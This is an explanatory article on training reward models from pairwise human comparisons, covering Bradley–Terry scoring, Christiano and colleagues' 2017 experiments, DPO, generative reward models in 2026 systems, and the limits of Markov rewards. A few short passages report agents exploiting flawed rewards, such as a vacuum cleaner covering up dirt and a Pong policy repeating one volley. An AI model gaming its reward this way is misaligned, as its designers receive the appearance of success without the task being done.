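# Learning reward models from pairwise human preferences: what comparisons can express that fixed rewards cannot, and where the method fails

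## What is a reward function, and why learn one from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest score. Traditionally, a designer writes the formula for that score, called the reward function, in advance. Another method is to show people two behaviours at a time, ask which is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict their answers. The first program then learns to score well on the reward model. Researchers tried this on simulated robots and video games, and companies later used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning that draws on human feedback instead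 of an engineered reward function.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot that delivers parcels along an office corridor is an example of an agent. Every second it observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action, such as rolling forward, turning or stopping. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and this rule may involve chance. A trajectory is the record of everything the robot observes and does in one run, from collecting the parcel to handing it over.

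The designer assigns points to what happens, such as 10 for the delivery, minus 1 for each second, and a penalty of *w* for scuffing the wall. The sum of the points along a trajectory is its return. There might be two ways round the bend. Taking it wide takes 9 seconds and never touches the wall, for a return of 10 − 9 = 1. Cutting the corner takes 6 seconds, for a return of 4 on a clean run and 4 − *w* on a run with a scuff. Because the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return, the average return over all the trajectories a policy might produce, weighted by their probability. If cutting the corner ends in a scuff one time in four, its expected return is 4 − *w*/4.

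The general form is short. In the notation of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of the scoring formulas in self-driving research, a trajectory τ has the return

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of G, written J(π). (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, which makes no difference here.) The function R takes in the current state, the action and the next state. A reward that depends on nothing earlier than that is a Markov reward. With a Markov reward the designer cannot make the third scuff of the day cost more than the first, unless the state itself includes a count of scuffs so far.

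A language model fits the same scheme. The prompt is the starting state, the response is what the agent does, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible response. The prompt and response together make up the trajectory. Usually the whole response gets one score, which is the return.

Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that every goal fits this form. Under this proposal, called the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed by assigning a number to each step, so that pursuing the goal is equivalent to maximizing the expected sum of those numbers. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman jointly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to state exactly what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, and they reach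 a qualified answer.

The hypothesis only concerns whether a formula matching what the designer wants exists. Even if one does, the designer may have no idea how to write it. Researchers turned to comparisons because of this practical difficulty, much more than because they doubted the hypothesis.

### How many points for a scuffed wall?

The wide route is worth 1 and the short one 4 − *w*/4, so the two are equal when *w* is 12. The robot cuts the corner and risks scuffing the wall if the penalty is 10, but takes the wide route if it is 15. A designer who chooses 10 has probably not decided that saving three seconds is worth a one-in-four chance of a scuff, but the robot will act on that trade-off. In general, it accepts any risk below 3/*w*. Somebody willing to accept one scuff in a hundred trips has to set *w* to 300, which is correct even though it looks absurd at thirty times the value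 of the delivery. If the penalty per second changes, *w* has to change with it.

Specialists get such numbers wrong too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing two imaginary cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. The other two did poorly on a stricter test, which calculates how large a risk of crashing each reward function makes acceptable, much like the 3/*w* calculation above. Nine is a small sample from one field, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all those projects used in training. Still, the error isn't subtle, and most of the work had appeared at leading conferences and in leading journals.

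Part of the cause is a practice called reward shaping. In 13 of the 19 publications in the review, the reward function gave points for how the car drove as well as for what it achieved, such as for keeping near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These hints can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy scores highest. For example, a car may lose points for changing lanes when it should do so to avoid a pedestrian.

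In a starker example from medicine, Zhao and colleagues (2009) simulated a chemotherapy trial with 1,000 virtual patients and had a program learn what dose to give each month for six months. Their reward had one part for survival, one for the patient's wellness and one for the size of the tumour. A cure added 15 points and a death subtracted 60. They set the penalty for death high because overall survival is the main endpoint in most phase III trials. That is a good reason for a large number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 60. On those two figures alone, four cures make up for one death, and a doctor might accept that trade for one cancer but refuse it for another.

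A designer who thinks nothing is worth a death still can't make the penalty infinite, because that breaks the standard algorithms. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) use this same cancer problem to show why in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. If every dose carries some risk of death, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm can't tell a careful policy from a reckless one. The designer therefore has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. Among the other problems Wirth and colleagues list is that a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up.

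With a comparison, the doctor doesn't have to assign a numerical value to death, only to judge that a treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient doesn't. But real treatments carry risks, and to choose between a strong dose and a weak one, somebody still has to judge how much extra risk a smaller tumour is worth. Comparisons can put that question in a form that people are able to answer.

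It is often unclear what a reward function for text should give points for. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots, and asks the reader which is better. Readers can prefer one without being able to write a formula for the quality of goldfish poems. There is also no right answer to check the poems against, as there is for a question such as who the president is.

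### From handwriting to chatbots

Deriving numbers from comparisons is a much older idea than reinforcement learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions will give different answers, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are. They are far apart on the scale if one wins nearly every time, and close together if it wins 55 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the law, the distance is 1.41 times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the winning share on a bell curve. A share of 50 per cent gives a distance of zero, and a share of 84 per cent gives a distance of 1.41. The unit is the standard deviation of how good a single specimen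 seems from one occasion to the next.

Thurstone called such a scale "at best an artificial construct", and later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he described its unit as "frankly subjective". He also thought it safe to pool the answers of many judges as long as the group did not divide over particular features of the items they were comparing, but people who rate chatbot answers sometimes do divide in this way.

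In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of the same family, in which the chance that one item beats another rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between their scores. Researchers later used this model to train reward models.

Reinforcement learning was late to use comparisons. In a 2011 conference paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented their work as a first step towards combining it with preference learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rankings and comparisons. Several groups followed, and Wirth and colleagues sort their methods by what the program learns. It can learn a policy directly from the comparisons, a model that predicts which of two trajectories the expert will prefer, or a utility function that assigns each trajectory a single number. With a utility function, the program then looks for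 the policy that makes this number large.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up from small early tasks and chose to learn a numerical reward. Their motivating example was a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, since nobody knows how to write the reward for such a task as a function of the robot's sensor readings. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 such answers brought the agent close to the level it reached with the true reward function. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

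The more telling result was on a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result shows what the method can do when the people judging know it well.

Researchers next applied the method to language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this work from Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 had people choose among four continuations of a text, to Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 used pairs of summaries, and then to general question answering and chat from 2022. The procedure stayed much the same. Researchers trained a reward model on the pooled choices of many paid raters, then optimised the language model against it. Lambert and colleagues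 see the main risk in moving reinforcement learning from control problems, where it was developed and success has a clear definition, to language, where success often has no clear definition.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who recommend comparisons may be making any of three claims: comparisons are easier to give than numbers, comparisons can express more than numbers, or a reward model keeps what the comparisons express. Any one of these could be true with the other two false, so the following sections test them separately.

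Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. This was one team's experience, and they gave no figure for the difference. In a related experiment, a computer stood in for the human and supplied either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better on the Atari games. But a computer gives both kinds of answer without effort or error, so the experiment tested how well the algorithm learns from each kind, not which kind people find easier to give. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* is more cautious and calls judging one trajectory better than another "sometimes easy".

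A reward function gives each trajectory a number, and numbers can always be put in order. A set of comparisons can express preferences that no such numbers reproduce. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or may insist that a late delivery and a scuffed wall cannot be compared. A single comparison, however, holds less information than a pair of scores. As Drago, Mussi and Metelli observe in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, it shows which trajectory is better but not by how much.

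There is reason for suspicion about the reward model from the start. Drago and colleagues rank three options: learning a policy directly from preferences, fitting a utility to whole trajectories, and fitting a Markov reward to single steps. Each is easier to compute than the one before it but loses some ability to represent what people prefer. Lambert concedes in a textbook that modelling preferences, at best, compresses many dimensions into one number. Nothing is lost if the preferences are, in the phrase of Christiano and colleagues, "generated by" a reward function, meaning that the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. If they are not, the training procedure still produces scores. In the 2017 experiments, people could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip.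 They left out the pairs that people were unable to compare, but the reward model still gave both clips a score.

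## How is a reward model trained from pairwise comparisons?

Training takes four steps. A policy produces two behaviours, a person picks the better one, a training program adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict such choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour scores higher. People make hundreds or thousands of these choices, and in some set-ups all four steps run at the same time.

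Before training a reward model, developers usually train the language model to imitate good answers that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain that developers go further because good answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or safety can rarely be captured by one correct response. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

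The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. One person asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. The dataset contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no reason for the choice, so a training program can't determine from this record whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or the length.

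### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model to connect choices with scores. The formula is older than its name. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to measure playing strength in tournaments. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

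P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent, that a person prefers A.

Now somebody compares the two and picks A. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that choice, so here it is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person had picked B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

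The program moves each score against the gradient of the loss. After a pick for A, the gradient is −0.27 for A's score and +0.27 for B's, so A's score goes up and B's goes down by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 1.227 and 0.173, and the predicted preference for A rises to 74 per cent. A pick for B would move the scores the other way and by more, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73 instead of 0.27, because the reward model had assigned that pick a low probability.

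The program adjusts scores indirectly, by changing the weights of a neural network, so one comparison also shifts the scores of other responses that resemble A or B. This is how a reward model can score a response that nobody has compared with anything.

### What the scores mean

If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, the reward gap settles at about 1, where 73 pushes of 0.27 that widen it balance 27 pushes of 0.73 that narrow it. In general, the gap settles at the log odds of the choice, here ln(73/27). An even split gives a gap of 0, 88 per cent agreement gives 2, and 99 per cent gives 4.6. Thurstone built his handwriting scale on the same idea, but with a bell curve instead of the logistic curve.

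The gap between two scores therefore reflects how often raters agree on which answer is better, and only indirectly how much the difference matters. Suppose one answer has a typing error in its first line and another recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If nearly every rater notices the typing error but only 60 per cent notice the dose, the reward model will penalise the typing error far more than the dangerous dose.

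If everyone always prefers A to B, training will keep widening the gap between their scores unless something else limits it, because no finite gap fits that preference perfectly. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, even the most obvious winner wins only 95 per cent of comparisons, and a single careless answer distorts the scores less.

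The absolute level of the scores has no meaning. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same 73 per cent as 1.2 and 0.2. Since people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such constants don't affect the best policy either, at least under the usual training objective described below. Developers often remove the ambiguity by shifting the scores so that their average is zero.

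### A score for each step or for the whole response

In the 2017 experiments, the reward model took in the agent's observation and action at a single step and returned a number. For the Atari games, it took in the last four observations. The program added up the numbers for each of the two clips and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the steps in the first clip are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1.2. If those in the second are worth 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, the total is 0.2, so the prediction for the first clip is again 73 per cent.

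A person's choice between two clips doesn't reveal which step made the difference, but the network can learn this from many clips. The result is a Markov reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use at every step. This method assumes that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues point out that their formula treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

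When the model scores single steps, adding a constant can also change which behavior is best. The constant cancels out between two clips of equal length, so the comparisons can't determine it, but whole runs may differ in length. In the corridor example, the wide route takes 9 seconds and the short one takes 6. Adding 2 points per second gives the wide route 18 extra points and the short route 12, which makes the wide route better whatever the penalty for a scuff. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks, though their reason was that the moment a run ends can reveal what the task is.

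For language models, developers usually score the whole response at once. They take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, for example), and the new layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting those weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the difference between the lists for the two responses. Developers normally train the rest of the network along with the weights.

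A score for the whole response can depend on how its parts fit together, so it can be lower when the conclusion contradicts the opening. But the score doesn't show which sentence raised or lowered it.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time. The policy trained against the current reward model, a program picked pairs of clips from the policy's latest runs, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. Contractors got one or two sentences describing each task and worked for 30 minutes to five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers on an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

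To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also ran the robotics tasks and Atari games with a computer that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the computer's to equally useful. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the computer's or slightly worse. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers judged the clips for two of the robots.

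Training on a learned reward sometimes works better than training on the true one. Robots trained with 1,400 computer-generated answers did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured clips in which the car was catching up with others, and the policy trained on their answers did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's score. On a task with a four-legged robot, training on human answers worked clearly better than training on the computer's, apparently because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". Some of what the reward model learned there came from the instructions rather than the contractors' own sense of good walking.

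Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the other cars. They judged these clips themselves.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without first having to work out what was happening. To choose which pairs to show people, they trained three reward models and picked the pairs on which the three disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

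Training could fail when all the comparisons were collected at the start. A policy trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and it had no comparisons of the behaviour the policy developed later.

### When the formula fits, and what happens when it doesn't

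This section has so far assumed that people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, but they may not. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and people could in principle split differently on each pair, while 10 scores have only nine independent differences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out when nine differences are enough to describe all the splits.

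The formula fits exactly if, for a given prompt, the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently. For example, one writer might supply the winners and another the losers, without seeing each other's work. Suppose response A makes up 60 per cent of the winners and 20 per cent of the losers, while response B makes up 20 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the losers. The right score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers, which is ln 3 = 1.10 for A and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for B. The formula converts the gap of 1.79 into an 86 per cent chance that A beats B. This matches the records, since A beats B in 24 per cent of them and B beats A in 4 per cent, so A wins 24 of every 28 comparisons between the two.

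Independence guarantees that the formula fits, but comparisons collected in other ways can fit it too. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever they do, some pair of independent writers would have produced the same preferences. Developers who generate good and bad responses separately can therefore expect the formula to fit, but those who make each winner by editing the loser have reason to doubt it. The researchers acknowledge that independence is hard to check in a large collection of texts.

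When no scores fit, training still ends somewhere. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, B to C 73 per cent of the time, and A to C also 73 per cent of the time. The first two figures require gaps of 1 each, so the gap between A and C should be 2, and A should beat C 88 per cent of the time. It doesn't, so the reward model has to compromise. If people compared each pair equally often, it ends up predicting about 66 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 80 per cent for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, although the order is right. (With a preference cycle, no scores even get every order right.)

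Pukdee and colleagues prove that this compromise is the closest fit in a precise sense. If people choose A over B with probability p and the reward model predicts q, the KL divergence between the two is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising the average of this quantity over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weighting matters. If people compared A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the prediction for that pair would be about 74 per cent, close to the truth, while the other two would fall to 63 per cent. The scores then depend on which questions somebody decided to ask, as well as on what people prefer.

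More data doesn't help with this kind of error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that fitted the formula and on others that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula fitted and 6.6 when it didn't, although the scores had approached the same closest fit in both cases.

### How many comparisons are enough?

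Pukdee and colleagues find that, when the formula fits, the number of comparisons needed depends on margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the gap between its two true scores. A reward model orders a pair correctly as long as its error is smaller than the margin, so pairs with close scores need more data than pairs with scores far apart.

Connectivity describes how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction for those pairs, so the comparisons don't determine whether A is better than C. One comparison between B and C would link the pairs, but weakly, because any error in it would affect every prediction between one pair and the other. A neural network also learns from similarities between responses, so Pukdee and colleagues use a more general measure for reward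 models, λ. It is small when two reward models can agree on the pairs in the data but disagree widely on the responses that matter.

Their guarantee combines the two. For any threshold k,

share of pairs in the right order ≥ share of pairs with a margin of at least k − D·C / (k²λ)

where D is a constant and C is an error term that is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided that the network is able to represent the true scores. Halving λ does as much damage as doubling C.

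The researchers also tried this on four public preference datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each, trained a small reward model on top of a fixed language model, and tested it on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin learned | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
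| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two collections that concentrate on safety, despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback had high values of both and did best, but it also had the advantage of matching the test. The theory doesn't explain the top two rows, where HH-RLHF has the higher margin and nearly four times the connectivity but did slightly worse. The "right" order also came from another reward model, not from people. The measure looks promising for spotting poorly matched training data before spending money on it, but this comparison covers only four collections.

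### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the obvious next step is to train the policy to get the highest possible score. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The policy π should make the following as large as possible:

average score of its responses − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the language model after supervised fine-tuning, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(response)/π_ref(response)) over the responses that π produces. β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence from π_ref.

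Suppose the reference policy gives A and B with equal probability, their scores are 1.2 and 0.2, and β is 1. Keeping the reference policy gives an average score of 0.7 with no penalty. Always answering A gives a score of 1.2 minus a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, which leaves 0.51. The best policy gives A 73 per cent of the time and scores 0.82 after the penalty. In general, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 0.5 it would give A 88 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1 almost always.

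Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy might produce the same high-scoring response every time. Developers can't list every possible response and rescale the probabilities, so they move towards the best policy in small steps, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

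Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the score of a response as β × ln(π(response)/π_ref(response)), plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in any comparison. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO matched or outperformed PPO on summaries, dialogue and control of sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO simplifies training but keeps the assumption that one score per response explains people's choices.

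### Preference reward models in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it, which gives what developers call a verifiable reward. For work that no program can check, developers increasingly write rubrics. A rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges the response on each one, and a formula combines the judgements into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). A language model can also compare whole responses in place of people, which is called AI feedback. Training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

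Preference reward models are still used alongside these methods, mostly to train how a model talks to people. NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first with verifiable rewards, which made up the main stage, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF to improve how it follows instructions and interacts with users. For a newer model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and again relied mainly on RLHF to train for chat.

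The reward model itself has changed more. NVIDIA now uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two possible responses, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It was trained partly on human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the switch by citing several studies in which generative models handled unfamiliar responses better than traditional Bradley–Terry models. The advantage seems to depend on size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models that output only a number did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved considerably between 7 and 32 billion.

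Generative reward models can be trained with much the same loss as ordinary reward models. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun trained one this way on selected pairs of responses, and uses it only for tasks without a verifiable answer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional reward models altogether. Rules or tests score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the language model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and is trained to judge and answer at the same time. This still required a small, varied set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, trained reward models and generative reward models, because rules are precise but narrow, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but less consistent. It also uses responses written by people to set the style.

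Preference labels may not be essential for ranking responses well. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward from rubrics, an overall score from a language model and automatic checks of requirements such as length, without collecting any human comparisons. On two tests of whether a reward ranks better responses higher, it did about as well as a much smaller trained reward model, scoring 85.1 and 91.1 against 84.1 and 92.8. But the language models that wrote and applied the rubrics may also have learned from human preferences in their own training, so the experiment doesn't show that human input is unnecessary.

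It is uncertain how common each approach is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on several large systems, but notes that developers often only partly document these criteria.

Most of these newer methods still give the policy one number per response. A judge that reads two responses together could produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Step 3.5 Flash* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the judge compares every new response with a fixed one, so it never compares A, B and C with each other and can't produce a cycle among them. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA's judge compared all the responses to a prompt in pairs, which could reveal a cycle, but the researchers then combined the results into one reward per response, which would remove it.

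## Which orderings can a fixed scalar reward not express?

A fixed scalar reward can fail to express a goal for two reasons. First, a Markov reward depends only on the current step, so it can't express goals that depend on how the steps fit together. Giving the reward a memory of earlier steps solves this problem. Second, even with memory, an agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards must rank gambles by that sum, and some goals require a ranking that no expected sum can produce.

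### The same action in both states

Suppose the corridor robot passes two pillars on every trip and can pass each on the left or on the right. The office manager wants it to pass both on the same side, so that people coming the other way know where it will be, but doesn't mind which side. The robot's state is just its position. It has four policies, and the manager prefers left-left and right-right to left-right and right-left.

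With a Markov reward, the points at the second pillar can't depend on what the robot did at the first. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards for going left and right at the first pillar, and L₂ and R₂ for those at the second. The four policies are then worth

- left-left: L₁ + L₂
- right-right: R₁ + R₂
- left-right: L₁ + R₂
- right-left: R₁ + L₂

The values of left-left and right-right add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the values of left-right and right-left. For the manager's two favourites to each score higher than both of the others, their sum would have to be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. For example, giving 1 point for each left and nothing for a right gives left-left 2 points but right-right none. Giving 2 points for a right at the second pillar raises right-right to 2, but also raises left-right to 3.

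This arithmetic relies on the robot passing both pillars whatever it does. Abel and colleagues prove a more general result for the mirror-image task, in which an agent must take different actions in two states. No Markov reward expresses that task, whatever the discount and however actions move the agent between the states. They also give the example of "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

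Adding the side the robot took at the first pillar to its state fixes this, because the reward can then give 1 point at the second pillar for a match. Remembering one fact makes learning only slightly harder, but a reward that may depend on the whole history makes it much harder. After 20 pillars there are more than a million possible records of lefts and rights, and a learning program would have to tell apart the ones that matter. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly for this reason and partly because such rewards are standard in the field.

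The restriction affects reward models that score single steps, such as those Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017. It hardly affects a chatbot that gets one score for a whole response.

### Sets of policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories

Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
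- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, such as one that puts reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above everything else

They consider only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the starting state reproduce the distinctions the designer made. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward expresses. The task with two states and different actions is an example for all three kinds.

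For sets of policies, the answer also depends on whether the designer wants the acceptable policies to tie for best or only to beat the unacceptable ones. Suppose the manager forbids only right-right. A reward of one point for each left gives left-left 2 points, left-right and right-left 1 point each, and right-right 0, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. But no reward can make only the three acceptable policies tie for best. A tie between left-left and left-right means that L₂ equals R₂, and a tie between left-left and right-left means that L₁ equals R₁, so right-right ties with them too.

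Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, a program computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring policy A to beat policy B therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

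They ran this check on random tasks in small random environments, with 200 tasks for each setting. A typical environment had four states and three actions, which makes 81 deterministic policies, and a typical task declared two of them acceptable. They report that the share of tasks that a reward could express was below 100 per cent in nearly all settings. The share was lower when tasks had more acceptable policies and when those policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But designers don't choose tasks at random, and two acceptable ways of doing a real job usually have something in common, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

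Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy the best one, so it is enough for a designer who wants only that behaviour. The reward could, for instance, give 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. They still regard the whole ranking as the better test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The one-point reward also requires the designer to know the right action in every state already.

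Multiple rewards can also solve the pillar problem. Suppose one reward gives +1 for a right at the first pillar and −1 for a right at the second, another does the reverse, and neither total may fall below zero. Left-left and right-right score zero on both rewards and pass, while left-right and right-left each score −1 on one reward and fail. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that enough rewards with minimum totals can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy behave identically in every state the agent visits. However, the method constrains only averages, so a robot that tosses a coin at each pillar also passes, because it averages zero on both rewards even though it changes sides on half its trips.

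### Four axioms for preferences between gambles

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the pillars are no longer an obstacle, but the agent still compares policies by expected return. Because outcomes are uncertain, each policy gives a lottery over trajectories, and the designer's goal amounts to a set of preferences between these lotteries.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such preferences fit an expected value, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

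- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preference cycles.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance p of B, and otherwise C. This must hold for every p above 0 and below 1.
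- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

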